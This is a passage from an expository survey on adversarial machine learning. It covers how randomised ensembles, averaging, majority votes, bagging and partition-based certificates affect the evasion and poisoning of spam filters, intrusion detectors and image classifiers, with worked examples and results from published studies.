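In the game Pinot and colleagues study, the attacker can move each input only a limited distance. The attacker loses a small amount λ for each input moved and gains 1 for each successful attack, so it moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender can then do better by reversing the classifier's decisions near the boundary, but the reversed decisions give the attacker new targets. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium if both sides use fixed strategies. The spam filter in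 the repeated 2004 game had a similar problem, since its utility kept alternating between two values.

They then show how to improve on any fixed classifier h1. The defender works out the best attack on h1 and finds the classifier h2 that does best against that attack. The system uses h1 with probability α and h2 otherwise. If α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker does strictly worse against this mixture than against h1 alone.

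Suppose λ is 0.1 and α is 0.95. An attack that fools only h2 succeeds 5% of the time, so its expected value of 0.05 is less than the penalty of 0.1, and the attacker doesn't use it. An attack that fools h1 succeeds 95% of the time instead of always, so its value after the penalty is 0.85 instead of 0.90. The mixture is only slightly better. Since α has to exceed 1 − λ, the improvement is always smaller than λ when λ is small, and if changes carry no penalty, the theorem guarantees no improvement.

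A mixture can do better than this in favourable cases. In one example with a few points on either side of a boundary, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. An equal mixture of the two halves the success rate of six of the original eight attacks but adds three new ones that work half the time, so the attacker can expect 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successes.

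Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network adversarially and the second in the ordinary way, on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. They reported an accuracy of 0.55 under an adaptive attack that took these probabilities into account, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the mixture was slightly less accurate (0.80 compared with 0.83).

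*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) presented a stronger attack that broke this defence by a large margin, and another group broke it independently in the same year. The earlier attack had been adaptive but not strong enough, so an ensemble may still be vulnerable even when an adaptive attack fails to fool it.

### When two members are better than one

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when drawing one of two classifiers at random lowers the adversarial risk. They assume the attacker knows both classifiers and the probability of drawing each, but not which one the system will draw.

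For each input, there are five possibilities. The table gives an example in which the system draws each member half the time.

| What the attacker can do to the input | Share of inputs | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both with the same change | 15% | 50% |
| Fool both members with the same change | 30% | 100% |
| Fool only the first member | 5% | 50% |
| Fool only the second member | 10% | 50% |
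| Fool neither | 40% | 0% |

On its own, the first member has an adversarial risk of 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.50, and the second has a risk of 0.55. Multiplying each share by the random draw's chance of an error and adding the products gives a risk of 0.45, which is lower than either.

In general, let η1 and η2 be the two members' adversarial risks, and let s be the share of inputs in the first row. An equal draw has an adversarial risk of

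½ (η1 + η2 − s).

An equal draw has a lower risk than the better member if and only if s is greater than the difference between η1 and η2. In the example, s is 0.15 and the difference is 0.05, so the draw helps. If s were only 0.02 and the members' risks stayed the same, an equal draw would have a risk of 0.515, and the defender should always use the first member. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the best choice is either an equal draw or the better member alone. Vorobeychik and Li had found the same for most of their models.

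The theorem explains why the 2020 defence failed. Its second network was not itself adversarially trained, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put that network's adversarial risk at 1, meaning that an attacker can fool it on every input. If the first network's risk is 0.58, the figure Pinot and colleagues reported for adversarial training alone, the difference is 0.42, and picking between the two at random would help only if s exceeded 0.42. For that, at least 72% of the inputs on which an attacker can fool the first network would have to be ones where the same change never fools the second.

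Even then, the reported accuracy was out of reach. An attacker who can fool the first network on 58% of inputs succeeds there at least 80% of the time, because the system draws that network 80% of the time. On the remaining 42%, fooling the second network succeeds 20% of the time. The adversarial risk is therefore at least

0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548,

which means an accuracy of at most about 0.45, well below the reported 0.55. An equal draw could not have reached more than 0.50.

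### The limits for larger ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag also derived limits for any number of members. If the members' adversarial risks are η1 ≤ η2 ≤ … ≤ ηM, the risk of a randomised ensemble is never higher than ηM, the risk of the worst member. It is also never lower than the smallest of the values

η1, η2/2, η3/3, …, ηM/M.

For three members with risks of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, these values are 0.50, 0.275 and 0.20, so the ensemble's risk lies between 0.20 and 0.60. These are the tightest limits possible from the members' individual risks alone.

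If all members are equally robust, the upper limit guarantees that picking one of them at random does no harm. Ensembles that average their members' scores have no such guarantee. The lower limit corresponds to the ideal case, in which no change fools two members at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this case very hard to approach in practice because of transfer, which means that an input made to fool one model tends to fool others too.

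They tested how much of the possible gain a designer can achieve. Their training method, BARRE, starts with one adversarially trained network. Each further network begins as a copy of the previous one and learns from images altered to fool the whole ensemble, including the new network. Training therefore accounts for the new network's own weaknesses, which the 2020 defence did not do for its second network. BARRE also adjusts the probability of picking each network.

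The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The networks are three standard designs, and the ensembles have four members for ResNet-18 and five for the other two.

| Network | One adversarially trained network | Random draw, members trained independently | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
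| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

In these 2023 results, picking a classifier at random raised accuracy under attack by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Most of this gain came from repeating ordinary adversarial training with different random starting points, and the special training added 0.3 to 1.6 points. With four members, the BARRE ensembles were within 0.1 points of averaged ensembles but ran only one network per image instead of four. The operator still has to train and store every member.

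The gain is small compared with what the lower limit allows. If four ResNet-18 networks each had an adversarial risk of 51.3%, the ideal ensemble would have a risk of 12.8%, but the measured risk was 47.9%. The true risk could be higher, because a stronger attack might find changes that this one missed.

### Both sides flip a coin

The attacker can randomise too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with items on a line. Half of all items belong to class A and sit at 0. The other half belong to class B, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. One classifier assigns everything below −½ to class B, and the other assigns everything above ½ to class B.

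Without an attack, each classifier misses half of class B and so misclassifies a quarter of all items. The attacker makes either classifier misclassify every item by moving the B items to 0, where both classifiers output A, and the A items to the side where that classifier outputs B.

If the system picks one of the two classifiers with equal probability, the attacker has to choose a side for each A item and succeeds only half the time. The B items still fool both classifiers at 0. The adversarial risk therefore falls from 1 to ½ + ¼ = ¾. Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula gives the same result, with two risks of 1 and s equal to ½.

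But if the attacker always moves the A items to the right, the defender can switch to the classifier that answers B only on the left and lower the risk to ½. If the attacker also flips a coin, neither side can gain by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, approximate equilibria of this kind exist when both sides can randomise. At such an equilibrium, it hardly matters which side has to commit to its strategy first.

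Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had already computed randomised attacks of this sort for an attacker facing several possible classifiers. But an attacker who knows the probabilities of a fixed mixture doesn't need to randomise, because for each input some single change does at least as well as any random choice among changes.

Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

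### What a fixed rule can do instead

In the example with items on a line, the coin flip has an adversarial risk of ¾, which is lower than that of either classifier it picks from. But a classifier that always answers A has a risk of ½, so the coin flip does not have a lower risk than every fixed classifier.

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why earlier studies disagreed about randomised classifiers. They give conditions under which a randomised ensemble has lower adversarial risk than every classifier in the set it draws from. But they also describe a larger set of fixed classifiers that contains one at least as good as the ensemble.

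With two classes, the fixed classifier can be one of the combining rules that security systems already use. Suppose all the inputs in the earlier table are spam, and a change fools a filter if it gets the message through. Under OR, a message gets through only if the same change gets it past both filters, which is possible for 30% of messages. Under AND, getting past either filter is enough, so 60% can get through. The random draw lets 45% through, halfway between the two. Its false positive rate on legitimate mail is also halfway between theirs.

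The better of OR and AND is therefore at least as good as an equal draw, however the operator weighs the two kinds of error. With more than two members, the equal draw is the average of all the rules that flag an input when at least k members raise an alarm. The best of these rules is again at least as good as the draw.

This argument assumes that changes within the limit don't reduce the attacker's gain, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues or the two-boundary example, where changes do reduce it. In that example, OR is the same as the stricter boundary and AND is the same as the looser one. A spammer who gains 5 changes the message to evade AND, but leaves it unchanged under OR or the random draw. The random draw blocks only half of the legitimate mail that falls between the boundaries, while OR blocks all of it. If the spammer sends many such messages, the random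 draw can have a lower total loss from errors than either rule.

With three or more classes, a random draw can beat every fixed classifier even if the attacker faces no penalty for changing an image. Suppose three equally common classes, A, B and C, contain one image each. For each pair of images, there is one altered version that the attacker can make from either. A fixed classifier must give each altered version a single label. Image A is safe only if both versions that can be made from it are labelled A, but then B and C each have a version with the wrong label. At most one of the three images is therefore safe, so the adversarial risk is at least two thirds.

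One classifier could answer A for the altered version shared by A and B, B for the one shared by B and C, and C for the one shared by C and A. A second could choose the other label each time. An attacker can fool either classifier on every image, but no single change fools both. Picking either classifier with equal probability therefore gives an adversarial risk of one half. This can't happen with only two classes, because two of the three images would share a class and the altered version they share would cause no conflict.

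Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such problems for discrete data. They note that most earlier theory covered only two classes, and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role when there are more. Most of these security systems only decide between malicious and legitimate, so they can't benefit from this.

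### Trying again

Adversarial risk counts a single attempt against each input. A spammer who sends a million copies to different people cares about the average, so this is a reasonable measure. An intruder who needs to get in only once can keep trying. If the system draws a new member each time, a change that succeeds half the time succeeds at least once in five independent attempts with probability

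1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

Over many attempts, a randomised ensemble becomes as easy to evade as an AND ensemble, because the attacker only has to fool one member and keep trying until the system picks it. A change that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Repeated attempts also remove the deterrent in the 2008 example. Suppose the filter picks a boundary at random for each e-mail, and the spammer needs only one copy to arrive. The spammer pays 3 to change the message once, and sending it again costs almost nothing. With two copies, at least one gets through 75% of the time, so the expected profit is 0.75 × 5 − 3 = 0.75, and the spammer does better to try than to give up, which was the best choice with a single attempt.

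An operator who picks a classifier once and keeps the choice secret avoids this problem, because the same classifier checks every copy. But an attacker can learn a fixed classifier more easily by probing it. Blocking a sender after the first alarm also helps, if the attacker can't easily return under another name.

The filter could use a secret function of each message to choose which classifier judges it. Identical copies would then get the same verdict, and different messages could still go to different classifiers. But an attacker could have the classifier chosen again by making an irrelevant change to the message, such as adding a space at the end.

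Another option is to draw several classifiers at random in advance and always use their majority vote, so that an attacker gains nothing by sending the same input again. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough classifiers, this vote has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the original randomised classifier. The number of classifiers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attacks considered.

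The vote also pushes the error rate toward 0% or 100%. If a single draw errs on an altered input 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent draws errs about 2% of the time, but if a single draw errs 60% of the time, the majority errs about 98% of the time. For an ensemble with only a few members, taking many draws amounts to a weighted vote of all of them.

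## Averaging or voting over many similar models

Averaging and voting use every member of an ensemble on each item, whereas a randomised ensemble uses one member at a time. The members are often very similar because they are produced by the same learning algorithm from slightly different samples of the same data. Such ensembles are easy to build because they need no new source of evidence, but their members may share weaknesses.

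### Spreading the weight over more features

A linear spam filter gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data. Spammers can often guess these words and undo most of the evidence with a few changes. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) therefore recommend making the weights as even as possible, so that a spammer has to change more words.

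Training for worst-case deletions has the same aim and the same possible cost in accuracy, but one of Kolcz and Teo's methods uses an ensemble. It trains the same algorithm L times, each time on a different random subset of the features, and averages the results. The final weight of feature i is

wi = (wi(1) + … + wi(L)) / L,

where a feature has a weight of 0 in every run that left it out. The result is one ordinary linear filter, so only training takes longer.

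Suppose a strong feature gets a weight of 4 and a weak one a weight of 1 when the algorithm trains on both. The weak feature's weight rises to 3 to compensate when the strong one is left out, and the strong feature's weight rises to 4.5 when the weak one is left out. If each run independently includes each feature with probability one half, and a feature that is left out has weight 0, the strong feature averages (4 + 4.5)/4 ≈ 2.1 and the weak one (1 + 3)/4 = 1. Averaging therefore reduces the strong feature's weight from four times the weak one's to about twice.

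This is almost the same as the random subspace method, an older way of building ensembles to improve accuracy. Bagging, which randomly samples training examples instead of features, might have a similar effect. A resample drawn with replacement, and as large as the original training set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Some resamples will lack the examples that make one word look so useful, so classifiers trained on them will give other words more weight. This is only an intuition, and it gives no estimate of how large the effect is.

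*Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), from the Cagliari group, took up the question of bagging and random subspaces, and a longer series of experiments by the same group followed. To measure evenness, the group used the share F(k) of the total weight that the k heaviest of n features hold, ignoring signs:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [ n − (F(1) + … + F(n)) ].

E is 1 if all weights are equal and 0 if a single feature has all the weight. For the earlier filter with weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, E is about 0.56.

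### When bagging and random subspaces helped

The Cagliari group trained two kinds of linear filter, support vector machines and logistic regression, on the first 20,000 e-mails of the TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 20,000. The features recorded whether each of 20,000 words was present in an e-mail. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. For random subspaces, the group trained each member on 30%, 50% or 80% of the words. For bagging, they trained each member on a resample 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set.

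The simulated spammer knew all the weights and went through the words from heaviest to lightest, deleting those that counted towards spam and adding those that counted against it, up to a fixed number of changes. The group scored each filter by the same area under the curve as in the 2006 intrusion detection tests but did not scale it, so a perfect filter scores 0.1.

Bagging made both kinds of filter harder to evade in every setting, and small resamples worked best. Random subspaces slightly improved logistic regression, except in ensembles with only five members. They never improved the support vector machine, even when they made its weights a little more uniform. Without an attack, nearly all the ensembles were slightly more accurate than the single filters.

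The spammer's knowledge mattered far more than the use of an ensemble. A spammer with full knowledge needed to change fewer than 20 words to lower the score of logistic regression to 0.08, whether the model was used alone or in an ensemble. A spammer with a partly scrambled ranking of the words needed more than 60 changes, and one who picked words in random order needed more than 400.

The results were nearly the reverse when the features were 549 SpamAssassin tests instead of words. Random subspaces now made the filter harder to evade in almost every setting, while bagging made hardly any difference. The likely reason is again the nine unusually strong tests of the text classifier. They perform well in nearly every resample of e-mails, so bagging keeps giving them large weights. A random 30% of the tests contains fewer than three of the nine on average, which forces the algorithm to use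 others. However, the random subspace filters were often less accurate than the single ones when nobody attacked.

SpamAssassin's default scores, which its developers adjust by hand, were less accurate on unaltered mail than the scores of either learning algorithm, but far more even. Against the spammer with full knowledge, they held up much better than the single learned filters and the bagged ones. Random subspaces matched them when the spammer could make many changes, and occasionally did better. However, the single learned filters did better than the default scores against a spammer who changed tests in random order. Even weights therefore protect mainly against attackers who know which features matter.

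They also do not require an ensemble, since the developers got similar protection by adjusting one set of scores. Bagging and random subspaces are convenient ways to find such scores, but the experiments did not compare them with a single filter that learned even weights directly.

### Finding the cheapest way past a forest

Averaging decision trees produces a model that no single small tree could represent, so the argument about linear filters does not apply. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the message contains more than three links, and ends at a leaf with a score. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data with random choices of features. Boosting, which includes AdaBoost, adds up the scores of trees trained one after another.

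Attackers often look for weak points by changing an item in small steps that each lower its score. This fails with trees, because the score stays constant until a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds and then jumps. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the attacker's problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with some yes/no variables. Some variables represent the results of the threshold tests, and others represent the leaf that the item reaches in each tree. Linear conditions keep these variables consistent and require the total score to fall below the detection threshold. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the item that satisfies all the conditions. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no smaller change works.

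Suppose a forest of three trees flags an item if its total score is above 0. The first tree adds 2 if feature a exceeds 5, the second adds 2 if a exceeds 3, and the third adds 2 if feature b exceeds 4. Each tree adds −1 otherwise. An item with a = 6 and b = 5 scores 6. An attacker can bring the score to 0 by lowering a by 3, which changes the votes of the first and second trees. Lowering a and b by 1 each also brings the score to 0, with a combined change of only 2. This changes the votes of the first and third trees, so the attacker evades detection even though the second tree still votes "malicious".

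According to the summary in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026), random forests and boosted trees were highly vulnerable to such attacks. Having many trees therefore did not protect the forest. The solver may need a very long time on large forests, but this only delays attackers who insist on the smallest change, and most would accept any change that works.

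### Transfer, and attacks that take the ensemble into account

For linear classifiers, how well an attack transfers from one to another depends on the angle between their weights. Suppose an attacker moves an item a distance η in the direction that does most damage to a classifier with weights v. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show that the margin of another classifier, with weights w, then falls by

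η × ‖w‖ × cos(v, w).

The attack transfers fully when both sets of weights point in the same direction (a cosine of 1) and has no effect on the second classifier when they are at right angles (a cosine of 0).

The same geometry explains why a test can make an ensemble look safer than it is. Take M classifiers with weights of length 1, all with the same margin m on some item and the same cosine c between every pair. An attacker needs a change of size m to fool one of them. Write

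q = (1 + (M − 1)c) / M.

An attacker who uses the best direction against one member needs a change of size m/q to fool the average. An adaptive attacker who targets the average itself needs only m/√q. The table shows both sizes for four members.

| Cosine between members | Change needed, aimed at one member | Change needed, aimed at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08m | 1.04m |
| 0.5 | 1.60m | 1.26m |
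| 0 | 4m | 2m |

With very similar members, the ensemble is only 4% harder to evade than one classifier. With members at right angles, it is twice as hard to evade, but a tester who attacked only one member would report four times as hard. The real gain also depends on every member having a margin of m on its own. Members at right angles that all detect the same spam must use different evidence, and resamples of one data set seldom contain enough different evidence for that.

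Neural networks have no such simple formula, but in principle an average of networks is as easy to attack as one network. The combined score is a smooth function of the input, so the attacker can use gradient descent to lower it. Each step takes M times as much computation because all M networks have to run.

Warren He and colleagues (2017) tested combinations of defences for image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. The defences' designers had proposed some of these combinations themselves, and another joined detectors from separate groups. Adaptive attacks still got past them by searching for small changes that defeated every defence in a combination at once.

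### Training the members to differ

Training might reduce transfer between members. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang et al., 2019) adds a term to the training objective that rewards members for giving different probabilities to the classes they do not choose. Given a picture of a cat, all members should answer "cat", but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". A change to the picture that pushes the first member towards "dog" would then be less likely to push the second the same way.

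Dbouk and Shanbhag list this method among those that rely on heuristics for diversity and later proved weak. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) presented the stronger attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The members' second choices on the training images do not firmly limit their behaviour on other inputs, and an adaptive attack searches for inputs that all the members get wrong. The attack succeeds if the average no longer favours the right answer, even when the members give different wrong answers.

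The method also does not help a detector with only two classes. If the first choice is "malicious", the second must be "legitimate", so the members' second choices cannot vary.

Zhang and colleagues proposed margin boosting in 2022 under the name MRBoost. An ensemble's margin on an image is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and the attacker tries to make this negative. MRBoost adds networks one by one and trains each to raise the whole ensemble's margins under attack. Each new network therefore learns from the ensemble's weak points, rather than just learning to differ from the other networks.

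Dbouk and Shanbhag measured the accuracy of such ensembles on CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8 on a scale of 255 as in their tests of random draws.

| Network | One member | Two | Three | Four | Operations per image, one and four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 44.68% | 46.09% | 46.34% | 81 million; 324 million |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 48.58% | 49.39% | 49.36% | 312 million; 1.2 billion |
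| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 50.72% | 52.15% | 52.15% | 1.1 billion; 4.4 billion |

In this case, some of the improvement came from combining the networks. Individually, the four ResNet-20 networks scored between 38.38% and 41.99% under attack, with the later ones weaker than the first, but together they reached 46.34%. Most of the gain came from the second and third members, and the fourth added at most a quarter of a percentage point.

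However, the ensemble uses four times as much computation as one of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that adversarially training a single larger network achieves about the same robustness with about the same computation. In their results, one MobileNetV1 needs slightly fewer operations than four ResNet-20 networks, scores 46.22% under attack compared with the ensemble's 46.34%, and is two percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. A designer with a fixed computing budget would have little reason to prefer the ensemble.

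### Ensembles from 2025 and 2026

These results on images are several years old, and some newer security designs combine classifiers with other techniques. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues turn an already trained classifier into an ensemble whose members each use a subset of the features, much like random subspaces. They choose the features by a score that is the sum of two parts. The first is the feature's share of the accuracy lost when its values are shuffled, and the second is 1 minus its share of the change in accuracy when small random noise is added to its values. Each member trains on its subset, with noisy copies of the training data added, and the system queries a random selection of members for each item.

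In tests on synthetic data, they report much greater resistance to evasion and good accuracy when there is no attack. Their attacker sees only the final label for each query, and they measure robustness by how many queries the attacker needs. The attacker uses one of Nelson and colleagues' search methods, which was designed for fixed classifiers. An attacker who expects random answers could repeat each query and take the most common answer. The score for features has a similar weakness, since a word may be important and insensitive to small random noise but still be the first one a spammer would remove.

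Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, average predictions over versions of the input as well as over models. A large language model writes several other posts with the same meaning as the original. Each of several detectors then estimates the probability that each version is harmful, and the system takes a weighted average of all these probabilities.

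Suppose an attacker misspells words in a hateful post so that every detector gives it a 0.1 probability of being hateful, but four rewritten versions without the misspellings each get 0.8. The average of the five scores is (0.1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.66, so the system flags the post. It catches the post because rewriting removed the misspellings. Adding more detectors alone would not have helped, because all of them missed the original.

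Chai and colleagues base the weights on disagreement. A version counts for less when the detectors disagree widely on it, and a detector counts for less when its answers vary widely between versions with the same meaning. Training alternates between the detectors and the network that sets the weights. Both train on altered posts, but on separate data, so that the weights do not reflect overfitting by the detectors. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on posts with hate speech, rumours and extremist content, including against attacks not used in training.

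They also prove a lower limit on the probability of a correct decision, and this limit rises with the number of rewritten versions. The proof assumes that the detectors usually classify those versions correctly. This is plausible for misspellings, which a rewritten version is unlikely to repeat. The assumption may fail when an attacker hides a threat in a polite euphemism, because the rewritten versions might be just as polite.

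### How an average can be worse than every member

None of this protects an average of scores in the worst case. Suppose three members each score an input +1 when they are right, and an attacker can make each of them score −10 on a different third of the inputs. On every input, the attacker targets the vulnerable member, and the total becomes −10 + 1 + 1 = −8. The average is therefore wrong on every input, even though each member alone has an adversarial risk of one third.

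| System | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Any one member | 33% |
| One member drawn at random | 33% |
| Average of the scores | 100% |
| Majority vote | 0% |

A random draw cannot do worse than the worst member, as the earlier limits show. The vote does best here because it ignores how confident each member is. Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores also limits the damage, since a probability cannot fall below 0. If the attacked member gives the right class a probability of 0, the average of three still favours that class as long as the other two each give it more than 0.75.

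Dbouk and Shanbhag prove the general point with a smaller example of two linear classifiers and two items. The first classifier's score is x1 + x2 and the second's is x1 − x2, and a score of 0 or more means class 1. The items (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) both belong to class 1. The first classifier scores them 1 and −3, and the second scores them −3 and 1, so the scores for each item sum to −2. If the items are equally common, each classifier is wrong half the time and the average is always wrong. The attacker doesn't affect this result, because the errors occur before anyone changes the items and the correct decisions survive any change smaller than about 0.7.

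The example shows that one confident error can outweigh a correct, low-confidence answer. This can also happen on ordinary data, but an attacker can search for such cases. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that the lack of a guarantee does not make averages inherently more vulnerable than other ensembles, and the gains from margin boosting support this claim.

### How much worse a vote can be

A majority vote does have a limit. Suppose M is odd and an attacker can fool each member on a share r of the inputs. To fool the vote, one change has to fool at least (M + 1)/2 members at once. Every input on which the vote fails therefore uses up at least (M + 1)/2 of the members' failures. The members' shares add up to Mr, so the share of inputs on which the vote fails is at most

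Mr ÷ (M + 1)/2 = 2Mr/(M + 1),

and of course never more than 1. This is 1.5r for three members and 1.83r for eleven, and it approaches 2r as the ensemble grows.

In the worst case, an attacker can fool the vote more often than any single member. Suppose r is 30%, and a single change can fool members 1 and 2 on 15% of inputs, members 1 and 3 on a separate 15%, and members 2 and 3 on another separate 15%. Each member fails on 30% of inputs, but the vote fails on 45%. In the study by Kuncheva and colleagues, the same arrangement of errors gave three members with 90% accuracy a vote with only 85% accuracy, but here an attacker produces the errors.

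In the best case for a vote, an attacker can fool each of three members on every input, but never two of them with the same change. Each member then has a risk of 100%, but the vote has a risk of 0. The members' individual risks are therefore a poor guide to the vote's risk, which depends on how often one change fools a majority. The designer can only measure that by attacking the vote itself.

### Independent failures and an attacker who can choose

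Hsu and colleagues prove two theorems about when voting helps. They study the many different models that do almost equally well on the same data, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. In both theorems, an odd number k of such models vote, and some fixed method of attack fools each of them with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the members fail independently, the vote fails with probability at most

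(2√(p(1 − p)))^k.

For p = 0.3 and 101 members, this is about 0.015%. The second theorem allows a correlation of up to ρ between the failures of any two members. The limit is then

V / (V + k(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is a much weaker promise. With p = 0.3, 101 members and a correlation of only 0.1, the limit is 36%, which is worse than the 30% of a single member. More members do not solve the problem, since the limit never falls below 34%. Even with an unlimited number of members, the theorem guarantees an improvement over a single member's rate of p only if

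ρ < ((½ − p) / (1 − p))²,

which is about 0.08 for p = 0.3 and 0.20 for p = 0.1. The vote may still do better than the limit, but then something other than the theorem has to show it.

Such small correlations are hard to achieve because some inputs are harder than others for every model. Suppose an attack fools each member with probability 0.5 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and the members' failures are otherwise independent. Each member then fails 30% of the time, and the correlation between failures is already 0.19. A very large vote would fail on about 25% of inputs, but the theorem guarantees only that it fails on at most 50%.

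A more serious problem is that the theorems assume a fixed attack, but an attacker who sees the whole ensemble can try many changes and keep one that fools a majority. Suppose each change fools each member with probability 0.3, independently of the other members and the other changes. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding a change that fools a majority on a given input.

| Changes the attacker can try | One member | Vote of three | Vote of eleven |
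|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 91.2% | 55.7% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.97% |

The vote of eleven is far safer than one member against a single attempt, but the difference has practically disappeared by 100 attempts, although the members are as independent as before. The attacker selects changes on which members fail together, so the theorem's condition no longer holds for those changes.

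More members could make up for this if they were independent. By the first theorem, about 213 of them would keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over a million possible changes. But a spammer can alter a message in far more than a million ways, and nobody knows how to train hundreds of accurate filters that fail independently on all of those changes.

Hsu and colleagues do not claim that diversity protects against every adaptive attack, but they consider it difficult in practice to attack several models at once, because doing so takes a lot of computation and there may be no change that fools all of them. The first reason is weak for small ensembles of trees, because an attacker can use Kantchelian and colleagues' program directly against a vote if each leaf counts as +1 or −1. The attacker also doesn't have to fool every model, since a majority is enough to change the vote.

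Their main use for diversity is replacing a model under attack, rather than voting. An operator who discovers an attack on the current model can switch to another equally accurate one without retraining. This helps only if the two models often disagree on the attacked inputs, because their error rates there can't differ by more than their rate of disagreement. If an attack makes the first model wrong 80% of the time and the second gives the same answer on 95% of the attacked inputs, the second is wrong at least 75% of the time.

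In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues computed all the changes that fooled the most accurate tree and tried them on the others. The trees that differed most from it on ordinary data were fooled least. This measures how well attacks on one tree transfer to others, not how well a vote among the trees would resist attack. They also report that switching to a replacement tree remained feasible when the attack targeted several trees together. But publishing many different trees allowed an attacker to reconstruct more of the training data. An attacker who has seen the replacement tree can also attack it next.

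## Voting against poisoned training data

Many spam filters learn from the mail they receive, so spammers can influence them by poisoning their training data. For example, a spammer can send messages full of ordinary business words. When recipients report these as spam, the filter learns to treat the words as suspicious and starts blocking legitimate mail. Ensembles have stronger guarantees against poisoning than against evasion. For some designs, a limited number of poisoned examples provably cannot change the ensemble's decision on a given item.

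### Diluting a few bad examples

The early evidence came from experiments. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) treat poisoned examples as outliers, meaning examples that differ greatly from the rest. Earlier work had shown that bagging can reduce the influence of outliers, especially if it draws the most outlying examples less often. Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detection system. They call their results preliminary but consider bagging "a very promising defence strategy" against poisoning.

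Drawing outliers less often can leave most members with clean training data. Suppose five of 10,000 training messages are poisoned. A resample of the same size contains five poisoned messages on average, counting repeats, and only 0.7% of resamples contain none. With ordinary bagging, the number therefore varies from member to member, but nearly every member trains on at least one. If bagging draws the poisoned messages a tenth as often, the average falls to 0.5, and about 61% of resamples contain none.

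To do this, the operator has to recognise the outliers, but an attacker may be able to write poisoned messages that look ordinary. Experiments with particular attacks can't rule that out.

### One part of the data for each member

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replaced resampling with a strict division of the training data. Their method gives each decision a certificate, which is a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter it. It has three steps:

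1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k.
2. One member trains on each part and never sees the others.
3. Each member votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

Each example's assignment to a part must depend only on that example. If the operator assigned messages to the parts in turn, inserting one message at the start would move every later message to a different part. Training on the same examples must also give the same result each time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

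Suppose 50 members vote 36 to 14 that a message is spam. Inserting or removing one training example changes one part, so it can affect only one member. At worst, that member switches from "spam" to "legitimate", and the gap between the classes shrinks by two votes, from 22 to 20. After 11 changes in 11 different parts, the vote is at worst 25 to 25. The certificate is 11 if ties go to "spam", but only 10 if they go to "legitimate", because the eleventh change could then flip the result.

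In general, if the winning class has A votes and a rival has B, the decision can withstand

⌊(A − B − t) / 2⌋

insertions or removals, where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the certificate is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 11 changes therefore covers five altered examples.

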